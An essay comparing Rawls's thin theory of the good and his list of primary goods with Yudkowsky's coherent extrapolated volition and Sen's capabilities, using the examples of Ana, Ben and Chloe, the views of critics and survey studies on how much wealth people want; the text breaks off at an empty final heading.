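# Primary Goods or People's Own Ends: Rawls's Thin Theory of the Good, Extrapolated Volition and Sen's Capabilities

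## What Rawls's parties want and what extrapolated volition looks for

Primary goods are all-purpose means, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income, that a person can use in pursuing almost any aim. The term comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999) that a society should compare its members' situations by their shares of these goods, not by how much satisfaction they get from them. Extrapolated volition, a later idea from writing on artificial intelligence, is what a person would want if they were better informed, more reflective and closer to the person they wish to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should take its aims from the extrapolated wishes of humanity.

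Both proposals address the same problem. A person or machine making decisions for a great many people who want different things needs an account of what is good for each of them. Rawls leaves those differences out of his account, while Yudkowsky would include them all, corrected for ignorance and confusion. The choice matters because someone with ample means, such as money and liberty, can still make no progress toward their ends, while someone else can live exactly as they wish on almost nothing.

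### The original position

Rawls sought principles to govern a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and its rules of property, through a thought experiment he called the original position. In it, the members of a society meet to choose those principles unanimously and permanently. If they met as they are, each would argue from his own circumstances. Rawls observes that a man who knew he was wealthy might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. So the members, whom Rawls calls the parties, choose behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, politics and human psychology, but not their own class, wealth, talents or strength. They do not even know their own conception of the good, which is a person's ordered set of final ends, attachments and beliefs about what makes a life worth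 living. Rawls argued that the parties would settle on equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would accept inequalities of income and authority only where these benefit the worst off.

To choose between principles, the parties behind the veil must prefer some results to others, but they do not know their own aims. Rawls therefore stipulates that they prefer more primary goods to fewer. Each party knows that he has some plan of life, though not which one, and reasons that liberty, opportunity and money will probably help with it. Rawls compares the parties to players who each try to score as many points as they can and do not care whether they beat the others. A party's plan may well consist of devotion to a church or to a sick child, so wanting more primary goods does not make him an egoist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, in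 his later writings Rawls increasingly described the parties as trustees, each doing the best they can for a citizen whose particular aims they do not know.

The philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel both thought that the parties know too little to choose rationally, because people cannot decide on ethical principles without knowing their main purposes in life. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the parties are choosing only the background conditions under which people will pursue their purposes, and they can know that personal security is worth having without knowing what they will do with it. That seems right for security, but it is less obvious for income, which some people have deliberately given up.

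### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a much smaller case. One of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. You know that it is in box B. If you hand him box A, you have done what he asked but haven't helped him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B.

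Yudkowsky gives several reasons why it is unhelpful to give Fred the box he chose. Fred will be disappointed, and he will look back and wish he had chosen otherwise. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have asked for box B had he known the diamond was there. All of these are true of Fred, but they need not all be true together. If Fred put box A in a cupboard and died without opening it, he would never be disappointed, but he would still have chosen differently had he known. Extrapolated volition relies on this last reason, because it concerns what someone would choose under better conditions, whether or not they ever regret their actual choice.

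Knowing Fred's volition does not settle how a helper should act on it. Yudkowsky notes that the helper could advise Fred to change his mind, open both boxes and let him look, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he is more careful next time.

So far the extrapolation is trivial, since it changes a single belief. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks what Fred would want the code of an AI to look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and different ways of teaching him would probably lead him to write different code. Yudkowsky thinks the question still makes sense, because some of Fred's present wishes clearly bear on it. Fred does not know what a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to fill it with paperclips. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal to do this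 for everyone at once. A powerful AI would work out from detailed knowledge of human minds what people would want, and act first on the wishes that agree. The reference page on the forum LessWrong notes that people also use the term more loosely, for what an idealized version of one person would want, without involving an AI. This looser sense is easier to compare with Rawls.

If Fred were behind Rawls's veil, he would no longer know that he wants a diamond, so he could not ask which box to open. He could ask only whether it would be good to be free to open boxes, and to have some money in case he likes what is in them.

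Rawls had considered and rejected an idea close to Yudkowsky's. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had held that the right course of action is the one that best advances the aims people would agree on after reflection, if they knew all the circumstances and cared about one another. Rawls objected that nobody could say what these people would agree on. With full information, he wrote, the problem would be hopelessly complicated, and even if it had a solution we could not "at present anyway" find it.

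That objection depends on who does the working out, and Yudkowsky would give the job to a machine far more capable than we are. But Rawls had a second reason for the veil, which more computing power does not address. If people's particular circumstances can influence the outcome, unjust circumstances will influence it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racial prejudices acquired in a segregated society. Weighing everybody's desires equally is hardly fair if some of those desires come from such prejudices. A defender of extrapolation will say that these desires would not survive better information and longer reflection. That may be right, but it is a prediction about people, and Rawls's veil excludes their prejudices whether or not the prediction is true.

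### Thin, full and thick

Rawls called his account of what the parties want the thin theory of the good, in contrast to his full theory. Both are accounts of what it is for something to be good. The thin theory explains what it is rational to want without using any principle of justice, because the parties rely on it to choose those principles, and the argument would be circular if the theory already contained them. Once the principles are chosen, Rawls uses them to build the full theory, a larger account of goodness.

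Rawls's remarks about assassins illustrate which judgments of goodness depend on principles of right. A man can be a good assassin in the sense that he has the skills that people who hire assassins rationally look for. We can say this without approving of anything he does and without a view about justice. To say whether he is a good person, we would have to judge his cause and his motives, which requires principles of right.

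Some of Rawls's critics use "thin" differently. Communitarians, who stress how far people's ends come from their communities, contrast it with "thick" and apply both words to the conceptions of the good that people hold. Weithman, in *Thin and full theories of good* (2015), an entry in a reference book on Rawls, warns that readers sometimes confuse this distinction with Rawls's own between thin and full theories. They are easy to confuse because "full" and "thick" both suggest that something has been added. But Rawls gets the full theory by adding principles of justice, and nobody could learn from that theory whether to take up the violin. A thick conception of the good belongs to a particular person and may be mostly about such pursuits. Thick ends are the detailed, particular aims in such a conception, as opposed to means that are useful for almost any aim.

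The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies "thick" and "thin" to the veil of ignorance. Rawls's veil is thick because it hides nearly everything particular. Utilitarians, who judge arrangements by the total or average satisfaction of desire, need only a thin veil, since their impartial chooser knows what everybody wants but not which of these people he is. A thick veil goes with a thin theory of the good because the less the parties know about their own ends, the less the account of what they want can include. An AI carrying out Yudkowsky's proposal would be closer to the utilitarian chooser because it would know everyone's thick ends, but it would correct those ends before acting on them.

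### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Three imaginary people can serve as examples. Ana is a contemplative who has taken a vow of poverty. She spends her days in prayer and silence and regards property as a distraction from her purpose. Ben is a violinist who wants to play string quartets as well as he can. Chloe uses a wheelchair and wants to run a shop.

One answer is that someone who wants to do well by all three people should try to give them all-purpose means, to use or not as they see fit. Another is to try to give each person whatever they would want on reflection. A third, from the economist Amartya Sen, is to look to the real freedom each person has to do and be things, such as moving about town or taking part in the life of a community.

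What to count as a person's advantage is a separate question from how to share it out. Robeyns (2011), in *The Capability Approach*, says that a theory of distributive justice must specify at least a metric, which is the good we compare between people, and a distributive rule, such as equality, a decent minimum for everyone, or priority for the worst off. In principle any metric can go with any rule. Primary goods and Sen's freedoms are two metrics. Crooked Timber's *Capabilitarian justice and meta-theoretical concerns* (2014) lists a third, welfare that philosophers have first "laundered" to remove unwanted influences. Extrapolated ends fit most naturally under that heading, with reflection and better information removing those influences. Yudkowsky's proposal also has something in the place of a distributive rule, since the AI is to act on what people's wishes have in common.

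Comparing the metrics apart from their theories like this can mislead. Robeyns relays a warning from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who compares a theory of justice to an engine with many parts and says that one cannot judge whole cars by comparing their wheels. The warning applies even more here, because Rawls was choosing rules for the institutions of a democratic society and Yudkowsky was choosing a goal for a machine.

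Still, the choice of metric can matter a good deal by itself. If we follow the rule that a society should be judged by how its worst-off member fares, who counts as worst off may depend on what we measure. Sen remarks in *Equality of What?* (1979) that people often credit Rawls with a version of this rule that measures utility, when in fact Rawls measures primary goods. Suppose Ana has no income but lives just as she would choose to after any amount of reflection. Ben earns £25,000 a year, but he cannot afford an instrument good enough for a place in a good quartet, the one thing he would still want on reflection. Chloe earns £30,000 and already has a small shop, but she cannot get into most of the buildings in her town or onto its buses. Ana is the worst off by income, Ben by how far he is from what he would want on reflection, and Chloe, probably, by what she is able to do.

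Rawls would object to the first verdict, with some reason. Income is only one of the primary goods, and Ana has the same liberties as the other two. He also compares broad social positions, such as that of the unskilled worker, not individuals. And he foresaw people like her: he says that once the veil lifts, some of the parties may discover that for religious reasons they do not want more primary goods, and nobody will make them take more.

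## How Rawls derives the list of primary goods

Rawls needs a reason to suppose that the parties want more primary goods, since some people may turn out not to want more of them. He takes it from an account of value he calls goodness as rationality, on which a person's good is, in brief, the satisfaction of rational desire. He traces this account to Aristotle and thinks utilitarians can accept it as readily as he does. Unusually, he applies it to people who do not know what they desire.

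### Goodness as rationality

Rawls builds his definition of good in three stages. In the first, something is a good thing of its kind if it has, to a higher degree than average, the properties it is rational to want in such things. A good watch, for example, keeps accurate time and is not too heavy. The criteria for watches and houses differ because people want them for different purposes.

At the second stage, a thing is good for a particular person if it has the properties that it is rational for that person to want, given their circumstances, abilities and plan of life. A violin with a huge, bright tone may be a good violin but a poor one for Ben, who has to blend with the three other players in his quartet. The third stage adds that the plan itself must be rational. If Ben would give up quartets once he found out what the life involves, the violin that suits his present plan may not be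 good for him.

For Rawls, a plan of life is a hierarchy of aims, with general ones at the top and details that people fill in as they go along. We know that we will always want to eat, for example, but we don't choose a dish until we have seen the menu. A plan is rational if it is consistent with certain principles of rational choice and if, among the plans that are, it is the one the person would choose after careful thought and with full knowledge of the relevant facts. The second condition is close to the question Yudkowsky asks about Fred.

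Rawls's principles of rational choice are modest. The first is to achieve a given end with the least means, or to get as much of the end as possible from given means. The second is to prefer a plan that achieves everything a rival plan would and more. For example, if you can do everything in Paris that you wanted to do in Rome, and more, it is rational to go to Paris. The third is to prefer the plan that makes some aims more likely to be achieved and none less likely, when both plans have roughly the same aims. The fourth is to keep options open while you are unsure which you will want. Rawls thinks the first two principles together make it rational, other things equal, to prefer greater means for realizing one's aims. So this preference comes from his account of rationality and doesn't depend on the veil of ignorance.

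### Taking the plan away

Behind the veil, the parties cannot apply the second and third stages of the definition directly, because they have no particular plan to consult. But they can still ask which things nearly any rational plan would require, given the loose structure just described. Rawls answers that there are things "a rational man wants whatever else he wants", and the main ones under society's control are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth.

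The reasoning can be made more exact than Rawls makes it. Suppose a trustee must choose between two societies on behalf of someone who will turn out to be Ana, Ben or Chloe. The societies differ only in that person's income, which is £20,000 a year in one and £30,000 in the other. Ben and Chloe would do better with the larger income, and Ana would do no worse, so long as she may give the money away. The larger income is therefore at least as good in every case and better in some, which decision theorists call weak dominance. The trustee can choose it without estimating how likely each case is. This shows how someone can have a basis for choosing without knowing their own plan, which MacIntyre and Sandel worried they would lack. The argument assumes that having means you do not want does you no harm, which some of Rawls's critics deny.

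Dominance also settles few choices. Suppose that the society with the larger income has banned Ana's religious order. Ben might still be better off there, but Ana would be much worse off, and the trustee can no longer choose without deciding how to weigh religious liberty against income. Rawls avoids most of these choices by putting his principles in a strict order, so that a society may not take away basic liberties in return for economic gains, at least under reasonably favourable conditions. Since everyone has the same basic liberties, we only need to weigh authority, income and wealth against one another when we compare social positions. But the parties are also supposed to choose the strict order, so they need a reason for it, and merely preferring more means to fewer does not give them one.

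### Ranking principles by shares

The parties can use the list to rank principles of justice by the share of primary goods each would secure for people in the various positions the parties might occupy. Rawls also uses primary goods to apply the principles once they are chosen. He defines the expectations of a social position as the primary goods that a typical person in it can look forward to. To apply his rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off, one has to identify the worst-off position and judge which arrangement gives the people in it better prospects, without measuring how much better or adding their gains to other people's losses. A utilitarian has to do both, and so needs a numerical scale of satisfaction that is comparable between persons.

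Rawls gives two replies to the objection that we should measure how far people succeed in their plans, and not what they have to work with, because they find happiness in carrying out those plans. He assumes that people can adjust their aims to the means they can expect. He also thinks that citizens could never agree on how successful each other's lives are, let alone how much those lives are worth, but could agree to compare shares of things that everybody normally needs. *Primary goods, social* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) quotes his later statement that the comparison must use features of people's circumstances that are "open to view".

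The second reply seems much better to me. Tax officials can find out what Ben earns, but they would need to know a lot about music and about Ben to find out how his playing is going. The first reply is reasonable when it means that Ben should manage with a cheaper violin, but it is harder to accept when a person's aims are already modest and the means still fall short.

Rawls also limits his argument to the design of a society's institutions. He treats separately the task of dividing a given stock of goods among particular people whose wants we know and who had no part in producing it. There, he says, it is natural to share the goods according to desires and needs, or even to aim at the greatest total satisfaction. His case for comparing people's means is therefore about rules for people who cooperate over a lifetime and have claims on what they produce.

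### Self-respect and its social bases

Rawls at first leaves self-respect out of the list for simplicity, although he calls it perhaps the most important primary good. He defines it as a person's secure conviction that their plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in their ability to carry it out, so far as this is within their power. A person needs the conviction for anything to seem worth doing and the confidence to persist.

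Primary goods are meant to be things people want whatever else they want, and self-respect arguably meets that test better than income does. Ana can live well without money, but she could hardly keep her vow for thirty years if she thought it worthless.

Rawls names two conditions that support the conviction. The first is having a plan that makes interesting demands on one's abilities. He bases this on what he calls the Aristotelian Principle, which holds that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities develop and the activity becomes more complex. The second is being appreciated by people one respects. Belonging to one group whose members value what one does is usually enough, and the group's level of achievement does not matter. Ben's quartet could be bad by professional standards and still give him this appreciation, provided that the other three are glad to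 have him.

Institutions can't give Ben self-respect, because they can't make him believe that his playing is worthwhile. Whether he has it depends on his friends, his temperament and how well his last concert went. But institutions can provide some of the conditions in which people tend to have self-respect, such as equal rights that everyone knows to be equal and a public refusal to rank citizens' ways of life. These conditions are the social bases of self-respect, and in his later work Rawls was careful to say that they belong on the list rather than the attitude itself. In 1971 he had often written as if the attitude were the primary good.

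The correction keeps the measure public. If the law forbade wheelchair users to vote, Chloe would lack one of the social bases of self-respect, and anyone could verify this by reading the law, even if she had plenty of self-respect. Ben might have every legal and social advantage and still despise himself, yet he would count as lacking nothing under the theory. This omission may not be a defect, since it is hard to see what a constitution could do for him.

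Rawls says the parties would go to almost any length to avoid social conditions that undermine self-respect, and he thinks a strong reason for adopting his principles is that they support self-respect better than the alternatives do. This part of the derivation relies on more psychology than the rest. People can see that money is useful without a theory of motivation, but it is a substantial claim about human beings that they need complex activities and the esteem of their associates.

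### Why health is not on the list

Health is at least as useful as income for nearly any plan. Ana needs some of it even to pray. Rawls counts health and vigour, intelligence and imagination as primary goods, but he calls them natural ones because social institutions influence who has them without directly controlling them. A legislature cannot give everybody a sound heart by passing a law, as it can give everybody a vote. To be on the list, therefore, a thing must be useful for almost any plan, and a society's main institutions must be able to distribute it.

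Rawls does take natural misfortune into account. He holds that the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns what institutions do about it. Under his principles, people with unusual gifts may profit from them only on terms that also benefit those who have less. These principles deal with a lack of marketable talent by addressing the low income it causes, so they give no grounds for helping someone who has a decent income but bad health.

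Rawls assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities lie within the normal range, so that questions of health care do not arise. He says that considering harder cases at this stage would be premature and could distract our moral judgment by arousing pity and anxiety. He adds that if his principle fails for people who take a full part in society, it would seem to fail in general. That is true, but a principle could work well for people in the normal range and badly for everyone else.

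Rawls's treatment of self-respect suggests that he could have left health itself off the list, since nobody can distribute it, and included its social bases, such as clean water, vaccination and access to a doctor. Institutions distribute these about as directly as they distribute opportunities. So the test of social control is a good reason to exclude health but not medical care, which only the assumption about the normal range excludes.

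### The list of 1982

Rawls gave the list its settled form in an essay of 1982, "Social Unity and Primary Goods". As Mandle and Reidy reproduce it, it has five parts:

1. the basic liberties, which include freedom of thought and conscience, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, the rule of law, and the political liberties;
2. freedom of movement and choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities;
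3. the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility, particularly in the main political and economic institutions;
4. income and wealth;
5. the social bases of self-respect.

The content of the list had changed little since 1971. It now specified the opportunities, gave positions of responsibility their own heading, and included the social bases of self-respect from the start. But Rawls's reason for thinking that these are the right five goods had changed considerably.

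### From what people want to what citizens need

In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls the original account of primary goods a serious weakness of the book. It left unclear whether something is a primary good simply because of the facts of human psychology, or also because of a moral ideal of the person. Rawls decided that the ideal also matters. This shift had begun by 1975, when he revised the text for a German translation and wrote in *A Kantian Conception of Equality* that to accept the principles of a conception of justice is also to accept an ideal of the person. His 1980 Dewey Lectures, *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, set out his theory's roots in Kant more fully. The revised edition, which incorporates the 1975 changes, still shows both stages. It describes primary goods in one place as things that a rational man wants, and two pages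 later as things that people normally need to carry out their plans.

On the new account, citizens have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand and act on principles of justice. The other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Citizens also have what Rawls calls higher-order interests in developing and using both powers. These are interests in being able to have a way of life, judge it and change it, rather than in any particular way of life. Primary goods are now what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate fully in society over a complete life.

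Most of the list follows fairly naturally. People need freedom of conscience and association to work out what they care about and to reconsider it. They need the political liberties and freedom of thought to judge whether their society's institutions are just. Free choice of occupation lets people act on a change of mind. Income and wealth are still useful for almost anything, and the new reason for including them is similar to the old one.

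The main advantage of the later account is that a survey of people's desires can no longer undermine the list. Suppose everyone in some society held the same religion and nobody saw any use for freedom of conscience. This would be evidence against including that freedom on the 1971 account, read as a claim about psychology, but not on the later account, because citizens would still need the freedom in order to examine their religion. Rawls also declined to draw up the list by averaging what the followers of existing religions and philosophies would need, although he thought this might look like the easiest way to win their agreement.

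Ana's freedom to leave her order is another example. She has no use for it in her present plan. On the original account, the parties could still have reason to choose it as insurance, since none of them knows whether she will be someone who wants to leave. On the revised account, Ana herself needs it, even if she is certain to stay, because without it she could not act on a decision to live differently.

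This also helps the trustee who could not decide between income and religious liberty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1973 that Rawls had not adequately explained why the parties would give the basic liberties priority. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) accepted this and replied that the priority rests on a liberal conception of the person and not on rational interests alone. If liberty and income are only two useful things, how much of one to give up for the other is a matter of taste. But if people need the liberties in order to have and revise their tastes, there is a reason to secure the liberties first. This reason is not conclusive, since severe poverty can also prevent people from developing these powers. Rawls therefore requires the priority only where a society's culture, institutions and wealth allow people to make effective use of their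 liberties.

In the same lecture, Rawls changes the first principle of justice to give each person a right to a "fully adequate" system of equal basic liberties, rather than the "most extensive" one. This fits the new justification, because a set of liberties can be judged adequate or inadequate for developing and exercising the two powers, while a preference for more means over fewer doesn't define how much is enough.

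### What the revision costs

In 1971 Rawls could say that he relied on a familiar account of goodness that his opponents shared, but he can no longer say this of the list. In a later essay, *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, he treats goodness as rationality and primary goods as separate ideas of the good. Someone who accepts the first may reject the second because they do not share the ideal of the citizen that goes with it. For instance, Ana's order may teach that wanting to revise one's ends is a temptation.

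The revision also disadvantages the people Rawls had set aside. In the original theory, he assumed that everyone is within the normal range as a simplification, which he could hope to drop later. In the revised theory, primary goods are by definition what people need as normal and fully cooperating members of society. The needs of someone too ill ever to take part are now harder to add because they do not fit that definition.

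The ideal of the citizen also does not generate the list by itself, and Rawls says it does not have to. He describes two ways of listing the basic liberties. One is to look at the constitutions of democratic states and see which liberties they protect and which of these have mattered where the constitution worked well. The other is to ask which liberties are essential for the two moral powers. He would start with any list that would lead the parties to prefer his principles to utilitarianism and the other traditional alternatives, and replace it whenever someone finds a list that the parties would prefer. He wants to keep it short, since each addition risks weakening the protection of the liberties that matter most. "Derivation" therefore slightly overstates what he does. The parties choose among proposals that philosophers and constitution-makers have already made, and the ideal of the citizen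 helps to explain why one proposal is better than another.

The revision also revives the worry about circularity that the thin theory was meant to prevent. If primary goods now depend on a moral ideal of citizens as free and equal, Rawls may seem to have built his conclusion into what the parties want. Weithman argues that he has not, and that the revised account still belongs to the thin theory. Rawls's definition of that theory supports Weithman's reading, since it excludes only principles of justice, and an ideal of the citizen is not one. Someone can believe that citizens have the two moral powers without having decided whether a society that gives everyone the same liberties should maximize average welfare or the prospects of its worst-off members. The 1971 argument also relied on moral ideas, since Rawls defended the veil of ignorance on grounds of fairness.

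I think Weithman's point answers the charge of circularity, though it does less to persuade a utilitarian. Someone can accept the ideal of citizens as free and equal, with a standing interest in revising their ends, and still question whether inequalities of income should benefit the worst off. They have much less room to question equal basic liberties, because accepting the ideal already means accepting most of the case for them.

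## Do primary goods serve every way of life equally?

Rawls's parties rank principles by shares of primary goods because they expect these goods to help with almost any plan of life. But a good can help with every plan and still help some plans far more than others. Thomas Nagel argued in "Rawls on Justice" (1973) that primary goods suit individualistic plans better than plans that depend on a shared way of life. Adina Schwartz argued in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) that more wealth is a setback for some people. If either is right, the parties' measure favours some people over others before anyone has proposed a principle of justice.

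### Ways of life that need other people

Nagel accepted that primary goods have some use in most plans, but he objected that they are most useful to people who want to live as they choose without interference. They are less useful to someone who believes that a good life is possible only in a certain kind of community, or only in a society that works together to develop people's higher capacities. Rawls gives each person a share of liberties and means, but someone with these beliefs also needs other people to live in particular ways.

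Ben has a mild form of this difficulty. He can use money and free time to practise, but no income will guarantee him three other players who want to rehearse with him every week. A hill-walker with the same share of primary goods can go walking without anyone's cooperation.

Ana depends on others much more. Suppose her convent costs £60,000 a year to run, and each of its twelve members raises £5,000 by selling candles. If six of them leave, each of the others must raise £10,000. The freedom to leave protects each sister, but it also lets the others leave her with a larger share of the costs. Ana would still have all her liberties and the same claim to income, but her way of life would be much harder to keep up.

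Nagel thought this made the original position itself less fair than Rawls supposed. Clearly the parties should not know their race or class. But if they must also not know their conceptions of the good, and they bargain for things that serve those conceptions unequally, a party who turns out to be Ana has bargained for what suits the hill-walker better.

### When more money is a setback

The trustee who preferred a society with an income of £30,000 to one with £20,000 assumed that the extra money could not hurt Ana, since she could give it away. Schwartz challenges that assumption by imagining someone who finds, once the veil lifts, that she is a socialist. This person wants a certain amount of material wealth and no more, and she objects to living in a society founded on a preference for more wealth over less. Even if she refused the extra income, she would still have to live in that society.

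Ana could object in the same way. If everyone around her convent is trying to earn more, the streets may be noisier, land may cost more, and young women who might have joined the order may grow up expecting salaries. Returning her own share would not change any of this.

Rawls partly agreed with this view of wealth. He wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that people want meaningful work in free association with others, and that beyond some point great wealth is more likely to be "a positive hindrance". His principles also don't require an economy to grow forever, since a society may stop saving once it has established just institutions. But as long as such a society measures the position of the worst off by their income, it must still prefer arrangements that raise that income, even if the worst off would rather have quieter streets.

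### Rawls's reply

Rawls answered both critics in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He said that people may decline their share, and that wanting wealth as a means is different from wanting to be rich. He also defined wealth broadly, as legal command over exchangeable means of satisfying needs and interests. Both associations and individuals can hold it. So a convent that owns its building has wealth, and Ana benefits from it although she owns nothing. This weakens the charge of individualism, because people can pool their primary goods to support a common life.

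Rawls also denied that fairness requires every way of life to do equally well. In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", he says it is neither possible nor desirable to enable everyone to advance whatever ends they have, since some people may want to oppress others as an end in itself. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguishes neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state can avoid trying to promote one permissible way of life over another, but it cannot prevent its institutions from affecting which ones attract followers. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state will probably die out in a just society.

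Rawls discusses religious sects that want to withdraw from the modern world. The state may require their children to learn about their constitutional rights, including that leaving the faith is not a crime. Rawls admits this may lead some children away from the sect, and says we may have to accept such effects with regret. He had been less sympathetic in 1975, when he suggested that if a way of life cannot keep its followers under equal freedom, we should question whether its passing is a loss. In the later book he agrees with Isaiah Berlin that every society excludes some ways of life, and that some of these may have been valuable.

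This is a good reply to anyone who demands equal success. A state that subsidized convents would help Ana but not the hill-walker, and no set of institutions could make every plan equally easy. The reply is less successful against Nagel's complaint about the choice of the measure. Ana's order needs only enough willing members, and it can survive without oppressing anyone or controlling the state. If it fails for lack of members, Rawls can call this unfortunate but not unjust. He can defend that judgment by appealing to the ideal on which he later based the list, that of citizens as people with an interest in being able to revise their ends. Anyone who shares this ideal has a reason to accept the unequal effects. Nagel was right to the extent that Rawls gives no such reason to someone who thinks a settled common life matters more than the ability to leave it.

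### Expensive tastes

Ben's other difficulty is that violins are expensive. A neighbour with the same £25,000 a year sings in a choir and needs only sheet music. If we care how well people succeed by their own standards, it may seem that Ben should have a larger income than his neighbour.

Rawls considers a similar pair, a person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He grants that equal incomes will not satisfy them equally. But he says that citizens partly form their own preferences, and that those with modest tastes have presumably adjusted their likes and dislikes to the income they could expect. It would be unfair to give them less to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline. Suppose the choir singer gave up the piano at twenty because she could not afford one. If the state now taxed her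 to help Ben buy a violin, she would be paying for his ambition after giving up her own.

In what Rawls calls a social division of responsibility, citizens together secure the basic liberties, fair opportunities and a fair share of the other primary goods for everyone, and each person then fits their aims to what they can expect. Wanting something intensely doesn't give anyone a claim to it. Rawls compares this to religious toleration, which doesn't depend on how strongly people oppose their neighbours' beliefs.

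Ben can hardly be blamed for poor foresight if his mother taught him the violin from the age of five and he could not now stop caring about it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice" (1989) that people can have a claim to help with expensive tastes that they could not have avoided and cannot now lose. He imagines a man who loves photography and hates fishing, at a time when photography is expensive and fishing is cheap, and thinks an egalitarian should subsidize the photography. Cohen later clarified that the question is whether people are responsible for their taste being expensive, not whether they are responsible for having it. Even if Ben had freely chosen the violin at eighteen, he would not be responsible for the scarcity of good instruments.

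In *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, Arneson objects to the idea that people can adjust their conception of the good to their circumstances. He says we choose a plan of life but not the values behind it, because we arrive at those by responding to reasons. A very poor peasant may sensibly plan only to keep his family alive, but his poverty does not make great art and music any less valuable. Ben can likewise decide to rent a violin or play with amateurs, but he cannot decide that quartets don't matter.

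Arneson adds that people differ in their ability to choose well. Two people may think equally hard about what to live for, and one may settle on worse aims because he reasons less well or is more easily swayed by the people around him. Norman Daniels, defending Rawls, says that if someone is badly irrational, society owes him treatment to restore his capacity for choice, rather than compensation for his choices. Arneson replies that treatment may be an inefficient way to improve someone's life, and that Daniels's proposal does nothing for people just rational enough not to qualify.

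A follower of Rawls can accept much of this. Rawls needs people to be able to take responsibility for their ends from now on, which they can do without having chosen them. Ben did not choose to love the violin, but he is best placed to decide what to do about it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin adds that people do not normally regard the things they care about most as handicaps. He makes an exception for cravings people wish they did not have, but Ben's love of quartets is not one of these, because he would not take a pill to be rid of it. But Cohen seems right to answer Dworkin that Ben can be glad he loves the violin and still regret what violins cost.

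The more persuasive defence is practical. To compensate people for unchosen tastes, officials would have to find out which tastes are unchosen, how deep they go and how much the lack of money harms each person's life. Arneson concedes that we may often be able to do little about such disadvantages in practice, but he thinks a theory of justice should still take account of them. If so, he and Rawls disagree less about what a tax office should do than about whether an injustice remains afterwards. Rawls's argument does not apply to private life. He says we rely on intimate knowledge of what a person wants when we choose a birthday present, and a friend who knew all about Ben's playing would have no reason to ignore it.

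Arneson also objects to the suggestion that Rawls must compare primary goods because nobody can compare lives. He asks why we should transfer anything from a healthy, rich and educated person to a sick, destitute and illiterate one if we cannot say that the second is likely to be living a worse life. On Rawls's later account, the reason is that the destitute person lacks things a citizen needs, and we can know this without ranking the two lives.

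Arneson complains that Rawls is too generous to people like Ana. He imagines Smith and Jones, who have equal talents and equally good childhoods. Smith chooses a well-paid life. Jones chooses a poorly paid one, perhaps to serve a worthy cause, and so falls into Rawls's worst-off group. Smith's group must then transfer money to Jones's. Rawls responded to such cases by proposing to count leisure as a primary good, so that people who choose not to work already have more of one such good. Ana's hours of prayer would then probably count as leisure, as a surfer's hours on the beach would. She might find that insulting, but officials would be ranking ways of life if they treated prayer differently from surfing.

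### How much money people want

Rawls expected people like Ana to be exceptions. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested a related assumption from economics, that people always want more than they have. They asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their absolutely ideal life, whether or not they could achieve it, and to say how much money they would want in it.

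People might name a small sum only to avoid the long hours, risks or crimes they associate with a large one. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that the researchers therefore asked people to choose a prize in a hypothetical lottery with the same odds for every prize. The prizes rose by factors of ten from $10,000 to $100 billion. A person with unlimited wants should have chosen $100 billion, which would have made them the richest person in the world.

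Only a minority in each country, from 8 to 39 per cent, chose the top prize. In 86 per cent of the countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Those who chose the top prize tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries with a stronger focus on group life and more acceptance of inequality, but no more or less common in richer countries than in poorer ones.

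Some economists responded by citing Richard Easterlin, who had argued in *Income and Happiness* that people's material aspirations grow with their incomes. According to Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the evidence came from an American survey, conducted between 1975 and 1991, in which people said which of ten goods, including a second car and a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that even as their incomes rose, people still wanted about two more of these goods than they had.

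In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the full data on 11,865 people and reached a different conclusion. About a third of them had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Someone who owned all ten goods might still want other things that money can buy, but on broader questions in the same survey, only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The reanalysis supports the lottery study's conclusion by a different method.

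People also choose less than the maximum of goods other than money. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people in nine places, and then in 27 countries, to choose their ideal levels of freedom, self-esteem, health, happiness and pleasure on scales from 0 to 100. Average answers mostly fell between 70 and 80, and were about six points lower in places where traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism have been most influential. But these scales only loosely measure Rawls's goods. A score of 100 for freedom meant "absolute freedom", and someone who chose 80 may still want all the basic liberties.

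### What the surveys can show

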